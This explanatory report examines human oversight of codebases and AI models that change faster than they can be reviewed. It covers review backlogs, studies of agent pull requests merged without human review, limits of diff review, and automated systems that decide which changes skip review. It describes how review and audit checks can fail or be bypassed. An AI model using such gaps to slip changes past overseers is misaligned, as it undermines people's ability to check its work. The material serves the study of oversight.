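# Oversight of artifacts that change faster than they can be inspected

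## What does it mean for a thing to change faster than it can be inspected?

People who rely on something they did not build usually rely on an inspection. An engineer examines a bridge, or an accountant goes through a company's books, and other people act on the verdict for months or years. This assumes that the thing stays more or less the same between the inspection and the use. For software and AI models, that assumption has weakened. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a text editor and a command line, now rewrite some codebases many times a day. Some companies retrain their models within hours, and others replace the model behind a familiar name without their customers doing anything. As a result, even a careful, correct inspection can end up describing a version that nobody uses any more.

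### The terms, in one example

A payment company's code might charge cards, work out fees and pay refunds. When a customer disputes a charge, the code sends their message to a language model, which sorts it as fraud, a faulty product or a misunderstanding, and the code acts on the answer. AI agents write most of the changes to the code. An *artifact* is the thing under oversight, and here it could be the codebase, the language model, or the system they form together. The choice matters because a verdict on the code alone doesn't cover the model's work.

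A *version* is the exact state of an artifact at one moment. Suppose an agent changes how the service rounds refunds in foreign currencies. It saves the edit as a *commit*, a recorded change that fixes a new version of the code. Git, the program most software teams use to track versions, labels the commit with a 40-character identifier, and anyone with the identifier can retrieve that exact version. The *diff* between the old version and the new one lists what the agent added, removed or altered, perhaps six lines in a codebase of several hundred thousand. The agent then opens a *pull request*, which submits the change for review before it is merged into the main copy of the code.

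The pull request also starts automated work. *CI/CD*, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery, is the automated building, testing and release of every change. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) defines continuous integration as a practice in which every programmer merges work at least once a day and an automated build, with tests, checks each merge. Continuous delivery means that the team can release the latest build whenever it chooses. Some teams go further and automatically release every change that passes the tests. Among other things, the tests check for *regressions*, which are things that worked in an earlier version and fail in a later one, such as refunds in yen that were right yesterday and are wrong today. Testing requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the artifact must do, such as "A refund never exceeds the original charge."

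The language model also has versions. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. A *checkpoint* is a saved set of weights that a developer can test or put into use.

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that an artifact has a stated property. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions in its glossary entry *Security Assurance*, one of which covers a claim that "has been or will be achieved". Past tests give direct evidence of what has been achieved, but a customer whose refund is due next week cares about what will be. An *audit* is an examination of an artifact against a standard by someone other than its maker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes two activities within an audit. Verifying means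 confirming a specific claim, and evaluating means measuring or describing how something behaves. An auditor of the payment service might verify that a person approved every change to the refund code last quarter, and evaluate how often the model classifies a fraud complaint as a misunderstanding.

### Who makes the change

What an overseer can see, and whether they can make a change wait, depends on who is changing the artifact.

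In the simplest case, the overseer's own organisation edits the code. A real example is the payments company Stripe, whose code moves more than $1 trillion a year. Stripe's *Minions*, an account of the company's coding agents, follows a change from start to finish. An engineer requests the change in a chat message. The agent works on an isolated machine with no access to live systems, runs automated checks that take under five seconds, and sends its work to the test system, which selects from more than three million tests. If some fail and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one more attempt. The engineer then checks the result and asks a second engineer to review it. In the second part of the account, Stripe reported merging more than 1,300 such pull requests a week, all reviewed by people but containing no human-written code.

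An overseer inside such a company can read the diff, return to any earlier version, and refuse to merge. They have nearly every advantage, but they lack time. Stripe counts developers' attention among its most constrained resources.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses users' reactions to train its coding model further and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. When a developer retrains its own model like this, it has both versions and decides what to release. But each round of training recalculates all the weights, so the diff between two checkpoints is a huge list of numerical changes, and no reviewer can tell from it what changed the model's behaviour. Fowler remarks that clear diffs exist almost only for text. The developer therefore has to test what the new checkpoint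 does, and Cursor runs it through sets of scored tasks before release.

The payment company is in an even worse position if someone else owns the model. It calls the model by name over the internet, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. Google Cloud has documented similar names for Gemini models, which automatically move to the newest stable version. These are examples of *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or retires the model that a name referred to. *Version drift* is harder to notice because the provider changes how it serves a model while the model keeps its name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault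 in how the two models handled image inputs and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Although this was an improvement and OpenAI announced it, customers who had tested the models on images in those three days now had results for a slightly different system from the one in use.

A customer can delay a change by requesting a dated version, which is a fixed snapshot with its date in the name. OpenAI set December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-5 version dated August 7, 2025, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. Customers are supposed to use the time to run representative requests through both the old model and its replacement.

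Agents edit the payment service's code and a provider alters its model, so the service's behaviour can change even on a day when the company merges no code.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

Code review used to keep up with code writing without anyone planning for it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) says this was because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more patches.

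Suppose the agents at the payment company open 60 pull requests a day and its engineers can properly review 40. The backlog grows by 20 a day. After 20 days it holds 400 pull requests, and a new one at the end of the queue waits ten days for review. That wait grows by half a day each day. If the agents then slow to 30 pull requests a day, the backlog shrinks by only ten a day and takes another 40 days to clear. *The End of Code Review* (2026) predicts a growing backlog in any organisation that speeds up the writing of code and still requires human approval.

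The status of the 400 changes depends on the company's rules. If nobody may merge a change before review, they are delayed work. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that insisting that a person read every line limits the agents' output to what the readers can handle. If agents may merge first and people review later, the changes are live code that no one has read. Engineers under pressure may also start to skim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a diff that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified. The team's records would then show that its capacity had risen to 60 changes a day and that the queue was gone.

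Even a team that keeps up on average has to wait. Pull requests come in irregularly and some take much longer to read than others, so work piles up in busy hours, and reviewers cannot store the spare time of quiet ones. The simplest model in queueing theory treats the whole review team as one server that takes changes in order, with random arrivals around a steady average and review times that vary at random too. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, it gives

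mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where the time includes both the waiting and the review itself. With a capacity of 40 a day and 36 arrivals, the result is 1/(40 − 36), a quarter of a day. With 39 arrivals it is 1/(40 − 39), a full day. Three more changes a day, an increase of about 8 percent, make the delay four times as long, and the average number of changes waiting or under review goes from 9 to 39. At 40 arrivals the formula has no answer, because the queue no longer settles around any average. The numbers are only illustrative. Agents often submit work in batches, for instance when an engineer starts several at once, and batches would make the delays longer than the formula gives. But the shape of the result is general enough: a manager who keeps reviewers busy all the time has also chosen a long queue.

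### The version checked and the version in use

Even if the payment company hired enough reviewers to eliminate its backlog, an artifact could still change while they were examining it. If an audit takes two weeks, or 336 hours, and the developer replaces the model every five hours, the model in use when the auditor delivers the report is about 67 versions on from the one the auditor started with. For code, two weeks at Stripe's rate would bring more than 2,600 merged pull requests from agents alone. The number of changes is a poor guide to how much the artifact changed. After 67 rounds of training, the property the auditor tested may be unchanged, or it may have eroded so gradually that no single round looked alarming, and nobody can tell which from the report.

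*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) describes the traditional periodic audit as a snapshot, since a system that learns may comply on the day of the audit but not later. It dates the idea of a continuous, largely automated alternative to 1989, long before current AI. Brundage and colleagues think some conclusions about frontier AI systems could become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model, and to lapse or drop a grade when one of these changes materially. They concede that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should count.

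Review before merging narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If an agent's pull request waits ten days in the payment company's queue, the engineers will have merged 400 others into the code the agent was working from. Fowler gives an example of how this can cause problems. One programmer moves part of a function's logic into the places that call the function, and corrects every call in the main copy. Another programmer, working in parallel, has added a new call that the first could not have seen. Each change works on its own, but a test fails when they are combined.

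A verdict applies to the version somebody checked, but people rely on the version in use. Applying the verdict to that version means assuming that no difference between the two affects the property in question. If the versions are identical, the assumption holds automatically, and for code a matching commit identifier is enough to establish this. A customer who knows a hosted model only by its name has no such identifier to compare. If the versions differ, somebody has to justify the assumption or do without the verdict.

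An overseer has several ways to respond, and most organisations will combine them. One is to inspect less for each change, reading only the six altered lines instead of the whole codebase. Another is to inspect faster, with automated tests or AI reviewers in place of human readers. The overseer can sometimes reuse evidence about an old version, if someone can show that the change could not have affected what the evidence covers. The company can also monitor the service in use and catch wrong refunds as they happen. A regulator or a large customer might approve a range of changes in advance, so that a version inside the range needs no new verdict. Or the people in charge can slow the changes down, which at the payment company would mean limiting the agents to fewer than 40 pull requests a day.

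## How far has human review fallen behind AI-written changes?

The payment company's queue is a made-up example, but economists have measured real ones. Two large studies, using different data and methods, found that coding agents increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. One of them also found that changes take about 50% longer to get through review after a firm adopts agents. Neither study counted the changes that nobody read. The evidence on those is much thinner and comes from surveys and from public records on GitHub, where developers store and share code.

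### Where the extra code goes

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, ran a matched event study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, combining the developers' public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, and compared how the two developers' activity changed from that week on. They went back a year because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately. They also required each pair to have been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks, so that a developer who took up an agent during a busy spell was compared with one who was also busy.

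They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

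Commits rose by 180 percent and releases, which are packaged versions for users, by 30 percent. Review can't explain the whole drop, because the steepest fall is from lines to files, before any reviewer sees the work. The gain also shrinks from 150 percent for pull requests to 30 percent for releases, but between those stages people decide what to build and when to ship it, as well as reviewing changes.

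Demirer and colleagues summarize the pattern with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer shifts the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At zero, the producer needs the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs a driver for each bus it runs, so more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

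In their model, if the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the later stage's output grows by the factor

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the later stage. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose θ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration. Then twice as many drafts give 21 percent more finished work. Ten times as many give 26 percent more, and so, to the nearest percent, does an unlimited supply. With an elasticity of 1, ten times as many drafts would more than triple the output.

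The figure of 0.25 depends on the model's assumptions that human effort is fixed and that AI output is worthless if nobody reviews it. In practice, a team can move people from writing to reviewing, and a team that merges changes unread still gets software, though its quality is uncertain. The release measure records only whether a release happened, so ten new features count the same as one small fix. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they did not cover software that companies build for internal use.

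### More drafts or worse drafts?

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change at a firm after it adopts agents with the change over the same months at firms that have not yet adopted them. The comparison is fair if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because when a firm adopted agents depended heavily on how long legal and security approval took.

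After adopting agents, firms produced 30 percent more lines of code, 20 percent more commits and 23 percent more pull requests. The number of tasks they finished rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from no change. The estimates rule out an increase above 12 percent, but an increase of 10 percent would still fit the data. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no shift toward bigger tasks.

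According to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49 percent and the number of comments on each by 35 percent, while the share of workers who review code grew by 14 percent. In any steady queue, the average number of items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. A firm that experienced both average effects, 23 percent more pull requests and 49 percent more time before each was merged, would therefore have about 83 percent more of them open at any moment.

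Reviewers might be slower because more changes arrive or because the changes are worse. Hiring reviewers helps with a higher volume of sound changes but does not improve the drafts. The best evidence for telling these causes apart is the share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, reports that this share was 13 percent before agents and rose by 12 percentage points afterwards. At a firm that used to open 100 pull requests a week, reviewers would have sent back 13. With agents, the firm would open 123, and reviewers would send back a quarter, or about 31. If only the volume had grown, they would have sent back 16. Most of the extra repair work therefore comes from the higher rate of requests, and the pull requests had not become significantly larger.

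The increase in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. By March 2026, according to Slashdot, AI tools wrote 23.3 percent of all review comments. If the 35 percent increase includes those comments, people may be writing about as many per pull request as before (135 × 0.767 ≈ 104, against 100 at the start). AI reviewers are less able to explain the 12-point rise in requested changes. They took part in only 10.8 percent of pull requests, so even if they had requested changes on every one, they would not quite account for the rise.

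Worse drafts are not the only remaining explanation, because stricter reviewers would send back more changes even if their quality stayed the same. Pipeline Mag also describes an interview from the paper in which a junior engineer recalled that, after AI-written commits caused outages, new rules required senior approval for AI-generated code. Only one senior colleague on that project could approve changes, and they got to the engineer's work about once a week, so changes had to wait. Jellyfish, summarising an earlier version of the study with 500 companies, said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. That could be true even if drafts got worse, as long as reviewers caught the problems. The evidence counts against volume as the whole explanation, but it isn't enough to tell whether drafts got worse or standards got tougher.

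### Merged without a recorded review

Chen and Stratton measured reviews that took place. Researchers look for changes that skipped review in open-source projects, whose pull requests anyone can inspect. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is the largest research collection, with 932,791 pull requests made by five coding agents up to August 1, 2025. It includes the review history for 33,596 of these, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). That history contains 28,875 review verdicts, so at least 4,721 of the 33,596 pull requests, or 14 percent, never received a formal verdict. The number is higher if any received more than one. However, some of the pull requests without a verdict were never merged, and an ordinary comment can serve as a review without being counted as one.

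Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a more direct and more recent count, found that 44.3 percent of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer on GitHub. The pull requests were merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. With a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between 38 and 51 percent. People had reviewed 87.5 percent of the pull requests from Cursor's agent but only a third of those from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sample covered six agents, so each agent's rate rests on a few dozen cases.

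Code with no recorded reviewer may still have been read, since a developer can watch an agent work, read the result on their own machine and merge it without leaving a review on GitHub. When reviewers are recorded, having more than one seems to make little difference to whether a change is merged. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that 81.2 percent of agent pull requests with a single reviewer were merged, against 80.3 percent where several people took part. The two groups did different work, though, as new features were the most common type with one reviewer and fixes were the most common with several.

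At companies, the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3 percent, according to Faros AI figures that Osmani cites. He stresses that no one decided to stop reviewing, and warns that Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, has a commercial interest. The relative increase is hard to interpret without its starting point, since a rise from 10 in every 100 to 13 would be about as large.

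*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compares agent and human code in about 110,000 pull requests, with the agents' work drawn from June to August 2025. It measures how much of the submitted code was still in place later (survival) and how much of it developers went on to change (churn). Agent-written code had more churn, and each of those later edits is another change for somebody to review.

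Churn is an ambiguous sign of quality. Developers rewrite bad code, but they also rewrite code in young projects whose purpose is still changing, and most of the agents' pull requests were in projects with very few stars. Popescu and colleagues identified agents by traces such as a branch name starting with "codex/", so agent work without such a trace could have been counted as human code. The agents they studied are also more than a year old, and the volume of agent work has grown greatly since then. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to coding agents as of December 1, 2026, 83 percent of them to Claude Code.

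### Inside the companies

O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. She said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do.

Suppose an engineer spends an hour a day reading a colleague's code, and then each engineer's daily output grows tenfold. Reading the same share of the code at the same speed would now take ten hours a day. People would have to read a much smaller share, read much faster, or have something else do the reading.

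LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code reviewer and gains if managers believe that their reviewers can't cope. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since AI tools arrived, review had slowed for 38 percent and sped up for 25 percent. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, though they may be remembering the exhausting ones. Sizes were flat in Chen and Stratton's records, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found in public data that merged agent pull requests tend to be smaller than human ones.

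In LeadDev's survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The sponsor's interest can't easily explain this answer, since the answer runs against it. The figure seems to conflict with Amplifying's finding that 44 percent of merges had no human reviewer, but LeadDev asked people about their organisations' habits, while Amplifying counted records in public projects. A company with paying customers and a compliance department has more reason to require approval than a volunteer does.

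### What an approval is worth

An approval on GitHub shows who approved a change and when, but not how long that person looked at the diff or whether they understood it. In the LeadDev survey, 58 percent said they grasp the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and another 11 percent mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Many of the manual reviews behind the 82 percent are probably of this kind. The time from submission to merging doesn't measure attention either, since a pull request can sit untouched for two days and then be read for thirty seconds. The median Codex pull request in Amplifying's data was merged after 11 minutes, which is enough time to review six changed lines but not two thousand.

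These figures also don't show that the unreviewed changes were worse. The closest evidence is the Faros data that Osmani cites, in which incidents per pull request more than tripled while unreviewed merges increased. But changes that people had approved could have caused those incidents. Simply comparing the defect rates of reviewed and unreviewed changes would also mislead, because sensible teams choose which changes to leave unreviewed. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If other teams do the same, unreviewed changes could have fewer defects than reviewed ones even where review works well. Many companies couldn't make the comparison anyway, since only 22 percent of the survey's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users.

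A company could measure both things itself. The payment company, for instance, could fully review a random sample of low-risk changes, let similar ones through on tests alone, and count the faults found in each group. To measure attention, it could occasionally plant a known error in a refund change, count how many reviewers approve it, and remove the error before the code goes live.

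## What can a reviewer learn by reading only the changes?

Reviewers rarely read a whole codebase. When an agent changes six lines of the payment company's code, the reviewer reads those six lines and trusts the other several hundred thousand. That is reasonable only if what earlier reviews concluded about the unread code is still true after the change. Reviewers seldom explain why it would be, and rapid edits by agents make every part of that reasoning less reliable.

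### The argument behind a diff review

A reviewer reads the description of the change and then the diff, which shows each edit with a few unchanged lines around it. If that isn't enough, they open other files, for instance to see which parts of the code call an altered function. They leave comments, the author revises the change, and the reviewer approves it once they believe it works as intended and breaks nothing.

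The approval concerns the change, but the team wants a verdict on the whole new version. It gets one by induction:

- The old version was acceptable.
- This change keeps an acceptable version acceptable.
- Therefore the new version is acceptable.

The new version then becomes the old version for the next change. If the team once had an acceptable version and every change since then was sound, today's version is acceptable too, even though nobody has read it from end to end.

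Many teams never had a reviewed version to start from. A codebase may have grown for years before anyone reviewed it, or an agent may have written the first 20,000 lines in an afternoon. Then a diff review can show at most that a change made nothing worse. A fault that was there from the beginning never appears in a diff, so reviewers find it only if they happen to open the right file.

A change is hard to check from its diff alone, because the diff leaves out the lines that depend on the changed ones. Reviewers will sometimes get it wrong, and the errors add up. If they wrongly approve one change in a thousand, then after 1,300 changes, about a week of agent work at Stripe, the chance that every approval was right is 0.999^1300, or 27 percent. Tests and users find some of the faults and engineers fix them, so real codebases don't accumulate faults at this rate. But a longer chain of approvals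 still gives less confidence that the code is correct.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer judged the change against the version it will be merged into, but this is often untrue when many agents work at once.

### Two sound changes that fail together

The payment company has a function that refunds money to a customer's card and refuses any refund larger than the original charge. Only two parts of the code call it, the support staff's refund screen and the dispute handler, and both already check the refund against the original charge before calling it. One morning, two agents start work from the same version of the code.

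While tidying up the code, one agent removes the amount check from the refund function, because every caller already validates the amount, and deletes the test for that check. The reviewer searches for callers, finds two, confirms that both validate the amount, and correctly approves the change.

The other agent is building a tool that refunds everyone who bought a ticket to a cancelled concert. The tool takes the amounts from the organiser's spreadsheet and passes them straight to the refund function. Its reviewer opens that function, sees the check, and approves the tool after concluding, also correctly, that the function will refuse an excessive amount.

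Git combines the two changes automatically because they touch different files. Now an organiser who types 500 instead of 50 sends a customer $500 for a $50 ticket. No test fails, since the cleanup deleted the only test of the check and the tests for the concert tool use ordinary amounts.

The reviewers established that the original version, V, is acceptable with the cleanup alone and with the concert tool alone. The induction depends on the step from V with the cleanup to V with both, which nobody examined. Checking such steps by reading would mean rereading every open change whenever another one merged. Sixty open changes form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. Very few pairs interact, but a reviewer can't tell which ones from either diff alone. A merge queue, which tests changes in combination before merging them, finds only the clashes that its tests cover. Keeping the redundant check would have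 been the simplest protection here, since it takes almost no time to run and protects future callers.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of diffs a day. Many are routine, but a small fraction cause severe outages through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or wrong settings.

### What reviewers catch

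Even before agents, code reviews were less about finding defects than people expected. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but reviewers also shared knowledge, kept the team aware of changes, and suggested other solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change was the key part of reviewing, and that the tools of the time met few of reviewers' needs for understanding it.

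Google's reviewers had similar priorities. According to Youssef's lecture slides on *Modern Code Review* (2018), they concentrated on whether code was readable and easy to maintain, and they welcomed defect finding without making it their only focus. The study, by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, combined 12 interviews and 44 survey responses with the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. The changes were small, with a median of 24 lines. Greiler reports in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that reviewers finished reviewing small changes within an hour and larger ones within five.

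These studies are about code that people wrote for colleagues to read, so at least two people understood each change after review. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it.

Some agents also submit much more code to read at once. Popescu and colleagues found a median of 376 changed lines in pull requests from Claude Code in mid-2025, against about 60 in human ones, while those from OpenAI's Codex were close to the human size. As the previous section mentioned, Ogenrwot and Businge found the opposite for agents in general. However, Popescu and colleagues recorded each pull request's size when it was opened, mostly in projects with few or no stars, whereas Ogenrwot and Businge added up the lines in every commit of pull requests that were later merged. The choice of agent and project seems to affect size more than whether an agent wrote the code.

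Meta's internal records show a clearer trend. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per diff merged by a person grew by 106 percent in a year. Diffs per developer grew by 51 percent, and the paper attributes over 80 percent of that growth to agents. If both averages apply to the same developers, each now merges about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

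Agents describe their changes well. Ogenrwot and Businge used language models to score how closely each description matched its diff in meaning, and agents scored slightly higher than people (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure). A good description helps a reviewer understand the change, which Bacchelli and Bird thought was important. But it wouldn't have helped with the refunds, even if both agents had described their changes perfectly.

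### When every step looks fine

Induction also fails when "acceptable" is a matter of degree. A reviewer can reasonably approve a change that makes a function slightly harder to follow. After fifty such changes the function may be unreadable, even though each approval was reasonable.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens when agents keep extending their own code. They wrote 36 programming problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text, and later has to add support for other languages, structural patterns and automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its code from the previous stage, but it gets no record of its earlier reasoning and cannot see the tests.

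Their measure of *structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple branch. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, suppose a program has five functions. One has complexity 12 and 49 lines, so its mass is 12 × √49 = 84. The other four each have complexity 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 16. The program's erosion is 84/148, or 57 percent. If an agent then adds eight branches and 15 lines to the largest function, that function's mass becomes 20 × √64 = 160, and erosion rises to 71 percent.

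Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and in 53 percent of the histories of 473 Python projects written largely by people, so decline is common without agents too. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of one shared helper, and any one of those pairs would look harmless in a diff.

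Better instructions reduced erosion, but across models they did little to stop code quality from declining from one stage to the next. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bloated patterns to avoid, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its code passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent.

That 14.8 percent was the best result of any agent, so these runs included steps that were not fully correct. GPT-5.5's code passed the tests of core functions at about two thirds of the stages, and erosion grew while much of the code still worked. The comparison with human projects is also rough, because a stage of new features is not equivalent to a commit. Newer models are now in use.

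The evidence on security is older. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten pieces of code that experts and analysis tools had found free of security flaws and had GPT-4o "improve" each one ten times in a row, under four kinds of instruction. The average number of flaws per sample was 2.1 in the first round and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 flaws in total, and even requests for better security led to 38. In one case the model began by removing a bounds check to make a memory function faster, which is the same kind of edit as the refund cleanup. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that in 96 such chains, also with GPT-4o, security got worse 28.6 percent of the time even when the instructions asked the model to strengthen it.

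Nobody reviewed the code between rounds in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, so the experiment can't show what a reviewer would have missed. It does suggest that comparing each version only with the previous one isn't enough to oversee a long series of plausible edits. A team can also compare today's version with one from six months ago, or set a fixed limit on complexity that no change may exceed.

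### Reading the riskiest changes

A team that can't read every diff properly has to choose which ones to read. Meta ranks its diffs with a *Diff Risk Score*, an estimate of how likely each one is to cause a serious incident. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compare the score with the simplest alternative, holding back diffs at random. If diffs cause all incidents, holding back a random 10 percent would catch about 10 percent of the incidents, so a useful score has to catch more than that by holding back the same number of diffs.

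Meta's earlier version was a logistic regression, a statistical formula that weighs about a dozen facts about a change, such as how many files it touches, how experienced the author is with them, and whether past incidents involved the same files. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a change that only added a comment. Abreu and colleagues then trained a language model on Meta's past diffs, each with a label of 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. For a new diff, the score comes from the probability the model gives to the label 1. They tested both on historical data:

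| Share of diffs held back | Incidents caught at random | By the regression | By the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

By 2026, Adams and colleagues had reported that flagging the riskiest 10 percent of diffs catches 60 percent of those that would cause an incident. This is a large gain for the effort, but it is weaker evidence that the unflagged diffs are safe. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 diffs would cause an incident. Reviewers read the 1,000 riskiest and, if they miss nothing in them, stop six incidents. The other four bad diffs are among the 9,000 unflagged ones, a rate of 1 in 2,250 compared with 1 in 1,000 overall, so an unflagged diff is only 2.25 times safer than an average one.

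Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, periods when engineers may not merge changes. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on live services. Meta now also uses the score in RADAR, a system that decides which diffs can skip human review. RADAR combines the score with fixed rules, an AI reviewer and automated checks. To skip review, a human-written diff must by default be among the safest 5 percent. For changes from AI tools with a good record, the threshold can be the safest 50 percent. RADAR excludes code subject to financial-reporting law, which might rule out much of the payment company's code.

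Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed diffs a third as often as other diffs, and the RADAR-reviewed diffs caused incidents one fiftieth as often. Since RADAR picks changes that look safe, its reversal and incident rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs at random and that it can be hard to trace an incident to one diff when several merge close together. The concert refund fault would be hard to trace for this reason, because neither diff caused it alone.

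At the other end of the scale, *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on over 15,000 diffs among the riskiest 5 percent. For a random part of them, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the RADAR comparison, but the result is a lower predicted risk, which may not lead to fewer incidents.

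A risk score designed for human authors may also be less reliable when agents write the changes, because it isn't obvious what experience with a file means for an agent that starts each task afresh. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, avoids this question by using only features of the diff. This also lets the score work on a codebase with no history.

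### Reading a sample

Factories faced a version of this problem long before software teams did. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods as they came off a production line, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out with its later variants. For code changes, it would work like this:

1. Read every change until *i* in a row are good.
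2. Then read only a random fraction *f* of the changes.
3. As soon as one of those turns out to be faulty, go back to reading everything.

The reviewer fixes every fault they find. If a share *p* of changes is faulty, the plan on average requires reading

u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i)

changes before *i* good ones come in a row. After that, an average of v = 1/(f × p) changes go by before the sample turns up a fault.

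With 2 percent faulty changes, i = 50 and f = 0.1, u is about 87 and v is 500. The reviewer reads all of the 87 and a tenth of the 500, which is about 137 out of 587, or 23.4 percent. After review, 2% × (1 − 0.234), or 1.53 percent, of changes are still faulty. On average, the payment company, with 60 changes a day, would read 14 of them and let through 0.92 of the 1.2 daily faults.

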